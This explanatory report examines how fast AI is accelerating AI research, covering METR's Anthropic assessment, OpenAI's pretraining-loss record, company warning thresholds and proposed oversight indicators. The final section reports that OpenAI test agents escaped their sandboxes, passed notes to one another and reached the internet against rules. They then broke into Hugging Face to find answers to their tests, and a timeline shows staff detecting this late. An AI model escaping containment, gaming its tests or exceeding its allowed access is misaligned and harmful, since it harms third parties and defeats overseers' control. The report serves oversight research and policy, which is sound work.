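Even that would not sustain the new pace, because researchers would use up the easy improvements sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research effort had been tripling each year. If that growth was just enough to maintain the old rate of progress, effort would have to grow almost 16-fold a year to keep algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast. Companies cannot hire people that quickly, so AI help would have to keep increasing to hold the pace steady. Cotra estimates that AI now speeds up researchers perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold,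 but their reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

The calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration. If better training methods caused half of it, Anthropic's researchers could be much less productive than Cotra thinks.

### Acceleration without a self-sustaining loop

If most of a twofold speedup comes from AI, it is strong evidence that AI accelerates AI research. It doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself, because a year of data with one apparent change of pace fits both a self-sustaining loop and a one-time gain.

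Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's estimates, divides the loop into three links in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. He thinks the assessment shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.

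Davidson's view of the second link changed less. A twofold speedup from labour without faster growth in computing power is evidence against chips and labour being such strong complements that extra labour barely helps. With a σ of 0.5, as in the earlier example, Anthropic would already be near the twofold ceiling on research effort. But Davidson always found it more plausible that a shortage of chips would start to slow research somewhat later, and a twofold speedup is little evidence about that, because a σ of 0.8 would put the ceiling much higher. Many improvements may also depend on ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

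He made only a small change for the third link. Reinforcement learning produced large gains for the effort invested, so part of the recent progress came from improvements that happened to be easier to find. If AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks, these improvements accounted for more of it.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that what follows "could go either way". Even if the loop fades, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society can't handle.

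### The case that automation is near

Many forecasters reacted more strongly. Lifland and colleagues write that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of the group and gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group defines this roughly as a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without AI. All of them now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

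The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Christiano had argued that weaker systems would give the world warning. He now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

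Several of these forecasts rest partly on METR's result, so they don't independently confirm it, but they do show how much it surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

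These forecasts are difficult mainly because of the work that AI still cannot do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". By Amdahl's law, this remaining work could limit the speedup for years if AI makes little progress on it, but the speedup could rise very quickly if AI learns to do it soon.

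The next year of scores should help distinguish between these possibilities. If the index kept rising by about 29 points a year, a one-time gain from better training methods would become more plausible, though growing help from AI could still be offsetting harder research. If it rose much faster without a new training method or faster growth in compute, the case for a self-reinforcing loop would be considerably stronger. To check, METR would need harder benchmarks and another period of access, and Anthropic decides whether to grant that access.

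## OpenAI's record of research activity and falling pretraining loss

In September 2026, two months before METR reported on Anthropic, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use AI. The company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. The term refers to a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

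At the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or roughly one agent per person running day and night. OpenAI measured running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described the ratio as more than three days of research output per human day.

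The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than at any time since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so part of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and monitoring of training runs grew noticeably afterwards, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Output is a crude measure of planning, because a one-paragraph decision can lead to thousands of lines of code, but OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

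Agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks of a few days presumably need even more help. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks where the outcome was uncertain, so success rates on open-ended work may be lower. The agents meet OpenAI's definition of an "intern" largely because that definition includes human direction.

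These figures measure research activity, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than activity does. In November it published a record of how good its base models had become.

### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Researchers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

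loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 3.2 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

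*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company keeps out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), except GPT-4.5's, which comes from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

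| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small reductions in loss compound over a long text. A reduction of 0.15 makes each correct token about 16% more likely and a correct passage of 100 tokens more than three million times as likely.

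In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues described how loss falls as models grow. It follows a power law in computing power, data and the number of parameters, as the podcast CoRecursive recounts. For computing power, a common form of this scaling law is

*L* = *E* + *kC*<sup>−α</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and *k* and α are constants. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never completely predictable. Suppose *E* is 0.5, the loss starts at 1, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the loss above *E*. Three tenfold increases then lower the loss to 0.95, 0.905 and about 0.865, so each one achieves less than the last. If compute grows by the same factor every year and the methods stay the same, loss should fall a little more slowly each year.

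### The change in early 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits put the speedup at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

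A fall in pretraining loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate but takes 11 months at the recent one. Another five or six months at that rate would bring the loss into the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. He thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

The sevenfold ratio is large partly because the earlier decline was slow. Most of that decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came almost three years later. If loss took about four years to fall from 0.99 to 0.76, it fell by an average of just under 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that.

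### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a long delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, gw (2026) argues that the jump matches what was already publicly known. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied existing improvements, and began to use computing power it had previously been unable to use well. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose base model gw thinks followed five or six months after Spud, could then have come from a further increase in scale. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but criticises METR for leaving it out.

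OpenAI's activity figures support gw's account of how the acceleration began. Loss started to fall faster in February, but the median researcher was using agents only modestly at the start of the year, and the agents' total running time stayed below human working time until June. A model released in February also relies on methods chosen months earlier, before its training run began. AI agents therefore probably did little to start the acceleration, though they could have contributed much more to models later in the year.

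Better training data is another plausible cause, whether people or AI systems prepared the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for the newer methods. Their experiments were tiny by frontier standards and ended before OpenAI's acceleration.

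New data can also lower the loss on one test without making the model much better at anything else. Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measure is misleading because recent models train on more code, and the test text is code. Patel and Han compared their models on benchmark questions instead, because a model trained on text similar to the test text has an unfair advantage in predicting it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against Ord's explanation. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The relationship between loss and capability hardly depended on which text he used. But he could not test OpenAI's models or use its private code, and OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out text.

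Changes in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can also distort the comparison. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this by converting the total loss to a common number of tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz notes that the published losses may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens, the models after GPT-4 may have improved more than the chart suggests, and correcting for this would make the later acceleration look smaller. But a change in 2024 can't explain a sudden fall in 2026.

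METR can show from each model's loss and date that the trend changed, but not how much each of these causes contributed. For that, it would also need to know how much compute each model used, what text it trained on and which methods were new. At Anthropic, METR had figures on training compute and staff numbers. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute could explain the fall, but if they lay well below it, better methods or data must have helped.

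Even that chart could not always separate compute from methods, because some methods, like the transformer, help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters little if a company measures its progress every few months, but OpenAI's pretraining losses cover about four years. METR would need OpenAI's research records to find out whether a person or an AI system had thought of a method.

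### Capability scores did not change in the same way

If models had begun to improve seven times as fast overall, their benchmark scores should have started rising faster too. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own index.

In a December research note, METR's staff suggested a reason. Models differ in how well they predict text, but also in how much they gain from producing more of it, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. Improving this second ability can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely changes. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says such notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

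The timing of earlier progress fits this hypothesis. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, OpenAI's loss was almost flat and companies were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions. OpenAI may therefore have relied mainly on reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and on pretraining in 2026, without much change in its overall pace. The factor of seven describes the change in only one ingredient of progress, so it cannot be used as a speedup factor for AI capability.

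### Kaplan's objection

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that loss is an excellent research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

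His main objection is that loss doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov's study suggests that pretraining loss misses about half of the progress in downloadable models. Capability at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which was 52% of the rate at which the best of these models improved. If the same held for leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Loss is therefore informative, but a company's progress could accelerate considerably through reinforcement learning without affecting its pretraining loss.

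Kaplan also expects a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying this could be "a more dangerous path". Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. When the limit rose, they might improve very suddenly, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in 2026.

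A company can also easily manipulate a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable the model is. Companies subject to a limit would have a reason to look for subtler tricks.

Loss can mislead even when it is measured honestly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time, for an average loss of about 1.02. A second model always gives the correct token 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5. Its average loss is lower, at about 0.92, although its first choice is always wrong.

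The risk of manipulation matters more for a future rule than for OpenAI's past results, because no agreed limit existed when the company trained these models. It would matter a great deal if overseers relied on pretraining loss as a warning.

### What an outsider could have seen

The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI has tracked this kind of score privately since at least 2019. It published the record on 22 November 2026, about nine months after loss began to fall faster. Staff with access to the figures could have noticed the change much sooner. In three months, loss falls about 0.03 further at the new rate than at the old rate, which is as much as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic would have been much harder to detect in three months.

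Outsiders could not have made the same measurement. OpenAI's customers use finished models and have neither the base models nor the private test code. Ivanov could measure loss only because the companies behind his 19 models had released them for download. The public capability indexes showed no change in early 2026. Brockman's remark about Spud was a clue that pretraining had improved, but he did not indicate by how much, and gw connected the remark with the fall in loss only after OpenAI and METR had published their charts.

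Anthropic had not published its losses either. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledged that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposed measuring how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power, but not pretraining loss. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic include loss figures, though he has no inside information.

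Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, in response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can use the losses to track each company's progress over time, but not to tell which company is ahead.

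Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish because the figures show competitors where it stands. OpenAI says it will keep reporting on its progress, and thinks the law should require all such companies to do the same. Kaplan's proposal includes outside evaluators who work inside the companies. If these evaluators could see the loss while a model was still training, they might learn of an acceleration months before the model's release.

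## Anthropic's warning threshold and the delay in judging it

A rising benchmark score or a falling loss is useful as a warning only if someone has decided beforehand what level calls for action. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused in large part by AI itself, as an early warning. In February 2026 the company thought its best model was far from automating research, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold. Those nine months are a rare chance to see how quickly a company and its outside evaluators recognise an acceleration.

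### What Anthropic counts as a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for a single model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI to speed up the company's overall progress so much that capabilities improve in one year as much as they would have in two at the old pace. Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, as Greenblatt's formula showed.

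Anthropic compares the current pace with two baselines: the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and the pace it would now expect without AI's contribution. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so a doubling that came from hiring or extra chips would not count. A one-time gain would not count either, because the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

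Anthropic plans to respond mainly by watching its own work more closely. It wants to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. It wants its own testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than all the outsiders it rewards for reporting such flaws.

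None of these steps pauses development. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The planned measures take time to build, so an early warning matters. If the recording system were finished six months after the pace of progress doubled, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would already have happened without it.

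### Two risk reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) devoted about five of its roughly 100 pages to automated research. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 could do long programming tasks well but was far from fully automating research. The company already expected to need new tests as models reached the top scores on existing ones.

As the tests lost their value, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

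METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. The lack of such reports is reassuring only when the public has used a model for months, so it would mean very little for a system available only to Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic then revised its threshold for automated research, a change listed in its *Risk Report* (2026). The current version of the policy took effect on 8 July. The report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have requested an outside review but did not. METR reviewed the part of the report on automated research as part of its work at Anthropic.

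Zinner reports that in the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come from causes other than AI, but believed AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

METR could also read the private version, which expressed more uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more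 informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. A government deciding whether to prepare for a takeoff would want to know the actual estimate. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which gave it a reason to favor a figure below two, but readers could not weigh that reason without seeing the estimate.

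### From "less than two" to "met"

In its review of 5 November, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had still been below it.

METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning. A laboratory could double its pace with models too weak or too well controlled to cause a catastrophe. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

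Anthropic's wording changed faster in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" an acceleration until later, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

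On 9 November Anthropic published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy counts a doubling of pace that Anthropic either observes or expects, so the company can meet the threshold before any one model demonstrates the doubling.

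Judging by expectation is better for early warning, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind the tested models is already finished. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a past trend. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. The most important warning the policy provides for reached the public as a revised paragraph in a share prospectus, and two days after the filing Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

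### How much progress fits into the delay

The time between 15 July and METR's review on 5 November was about 16 weeks. If AI was improving at twice the old pace, those weeks contained 32 weeks of progress by the old standard. At ten times the old pace they would have contained 160 weeks, or about three years. In general,

progress during the delay = length of the delay × speedup factor

The table applies this to three delays. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. The longest delay assumes that a company reports every six months and needs another month to publish. An acceleration that began just after the period covered by one report would then become public seven months later.

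| Delay | Progress at 2 times the old pace | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (15 July to the August report) | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 16 weeks (15 July to METR's review) | 32 weeks | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Seven months (six-monthly reports) | 14 months | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |

These figures assume a constant pace. If the pace rose steadily from twice to four times the old one, the 16 weeks would contain about 46 weeks of progress at the old pace instead of 32.

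The 16 weeks are how long outsiders waited for an independent judgement about the state of the company on a particular day. They don't measure how long detection took, because nobody knows whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR's review came within weeks if Anthropic crossed it in October, but the delay was longer than 16 weeks if it crossed in the spring. METR spent eleven of the 16 weeks at Anthropic, so most of the wait went on collecting and analysing evidence.

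Overseers also learned of the speedup at different times. Anthropic's staff had an estimate close to twofold by mid-August at the latest, and METR's team saw it while working there. Governments and the public learned in November, unless Anthropic had told an official privately. A 16-week delay is probably manageable with a twofold speedup, since it allows 32 weeks of progress at the old pace, less than the industry used to make between major generations of models. With a tenfold speedup, the same delay would mean judging systems that were about three years of old-pace progress behind the laboratory's latest.

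A company can also overlook problems that are easier to see than a change of pace. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, an automatic filter meant to block requests for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

### Why the factor is hard to read

The threshold requires more precision than the measurements can provide. On Anthropic's capability index, the difference between factors of 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, which is smaller than the gap between two versions of what may be the same underlying model. METR's wide confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the choice of which models to include adds further uncertainty.

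The baseline is just as uncertain. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace the company sustained without much help from AI. If that pace were 18 points a year instead of the 15 in METR's comparison, the factor would be only 1.6. Nobody can observe the other baseline, which is how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI.

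Anthropic's employees also disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, which the threshold depends on. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Surveys are a poor substitute for measurement here. In a 2026 METR survey, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. But METR's trial with tools from early 2025 found that experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. The groups and questions differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the comparison gives little reason to trust survey answers about as precise a figure as a factor of two.

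Standard tests are also becoming less useful. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tried in March 2026 to measure the time horizon of an early version of the model. METR could conclude only that it was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A test with an interval that wide cannot show whether the next model arrived a few months ahead of the old trend.

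Internal models would make the evidence more complete, but only the developer has them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and that the documentation for a smaller Haiku model gave about 1.7. When METR included recent internal models, the estimate rose to about 1.9. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. However, it relied on the company's scores and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

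### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies have chosen different warning signs. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" level for a model that, relative to a 2024 baseline, helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI committed to halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

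A fivefold acceleration would be much easier to distinguish from noise than a doubling. But if OpenAI waited three months at that pace, it would make 15 months of progress at the old rate before it met the condition, and more before outsiders heard about it. The criterion of a superhuman research scientist could give an earlier warning if OpenAI had tests hard enough to identify one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines two levels without a numerical threshold. One is for AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and the other is for AI that can fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a comparable cost. Leaving out a number avoids disputes over the difference between 1.97 and 2, but it gives the company even more freedom to decide what counts as substantial.

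Each of the three companies judges whether it has met its own threshold. Their baselines differ, so Anthropic could meet its threshold while a rival improving just as fast remained far below its own.

### Indicators that could give an earlier warning

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which Alan Chan and four co-authors published in March 2026, proposes tracking the oversight gap as well as the pace of progress. The gap is the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If AI agents make 1,000 decisions a week that a person ought to check, and staff check 800 of them, the gap is 200. If the agents then make 2,000 such decisions a week and staff check 1,000, the gap grows to 1,000 even though staff are checking more.

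A threshold based only on pace misses this. A laboratory that doubled both its pace and its amount of reliable checking might be no worse off, whereas one that sped up by 50% and dismissed its reviewers could be much worse off. AI can narrow the gap by keeping detailed logs of its work and helping people search them. It can also widen the gap by producing results that are harder to understand, or by leaving researchers with so little hands-on work that they lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes.

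Chan and the co-authors propose more than a dozen indicators for following both sides. Several are ordinary business records that a company could update every month:

| Indicator | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on computing rather than staff | AI is replacing human research labour |
| Division of computing power between uses | More chips are running AI researchers, or fewer are serving safety work |
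| How researchers spend their time | People are moving from doing research to checking it, or doing neither |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People are giving up control over choices that are hard to reverse |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Agents can act without approval in more places |
| Errors that a later audit finds in approved work | Reviewers are missing more than they did before |
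| Incidents in which AI evades controls | Containment or monitoring is failing |

The first two indicators could have changed well before Anthropic's benchmark scores did, since a company has to assign chips to AI researchers before they can improve a model. They are ambiguous on their own, because a company also spends more on computing when it buys more chips. The paper therefore recommends combining indicators. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while audits found more defects in its work, that would be far more worrying than either change alone.

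The audits test oversight most directly but take the most effort, because experts would have to recheck approved work and look for what the reviewers missed. Incident counts take less effort but depend on someone noticing the incidents. What OpenAI's agents had done at the company Hugging Face, for example, was discovered late. A laboratory with poor monitoring could therefore report very few incidents.

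Some of these figures would help competitors, so the paper suggests that companies share them confidentially with governments or auditors. Officials could then publish industry totals. Outside researchers can already estimate a few of the figures, including staff numbers and the division of computing power, but not how often AI makes important research decisions.

### Reporting duties for internal use

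Current laws require little of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

The law does not require companies to report a speedup factor or any of the indicators in the table. A doubling of the pace of research is not in itself an incident that a developer must report. A quarterly summary could also arrive too late, because at ten times the old pace, developers would make two and a half years' worth of progress in three months.

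In their position paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports. To judge whether a takeoff is likely, officials would need to know what limits research. To detect the start of one, they would need figures on the pace of progress and the share of research contributions that AI makes. To understand the danger of losing control, they would need to know how companies decide to use internal systems more widely, who oversees those systems and what has gone wrong. Companies already track some of this voluntarily, but the coverage is uneven.

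More frequent reports would still reflect what a company chose to measure, so Chan and colleagues also propose access for independent auditors or government evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to require speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as well as embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

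Evaluators who already knew the company's data might reach a judgement in two weeks instead of 16. Even if AI were advancing at ten times the old pace, it would make only about as much progress in those two weeks as it used to make in 20. Governments and the public would learn that the threshold had been crossed that much sooner only if the evaluators could report it without the company's permission.

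## The Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff did not find out for nine days, although some of them had seen signs of trouble since late May. A break-in like this should be easier to notice than a change in the pace of research, because it leaves logs and has a victim.

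### The intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (closed test environments) and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. Some agents got onto the internet, looked for the answers to their test tasks, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack.

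OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist at hard tasks and work with other agents. The company describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks, which suggests that agents can do serious damage without a hidden long-term goal. Only a few employees used the model, so there were no customers to notice and report problems with its behavior.

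### Signs before the attack

OpenAI later reconstructed what the agents had done and what its staff had known at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Began exchanging notes through an internal service that supplies software | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the same service | Around this time, one team saw some of the notes and some of the forbidden internet access |
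| 27 June | Scanned the research network | After an automatic alert, staff traced the activity to a security test and decided not to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After a second alert, staff found that agents controlled the service, took it offline and blocked the routes they knew of |
| 8 July | Found new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet | Security tests had resumed the day before |
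| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | After a third alert, staff began to investigate |
| 20 July | – | Staff linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
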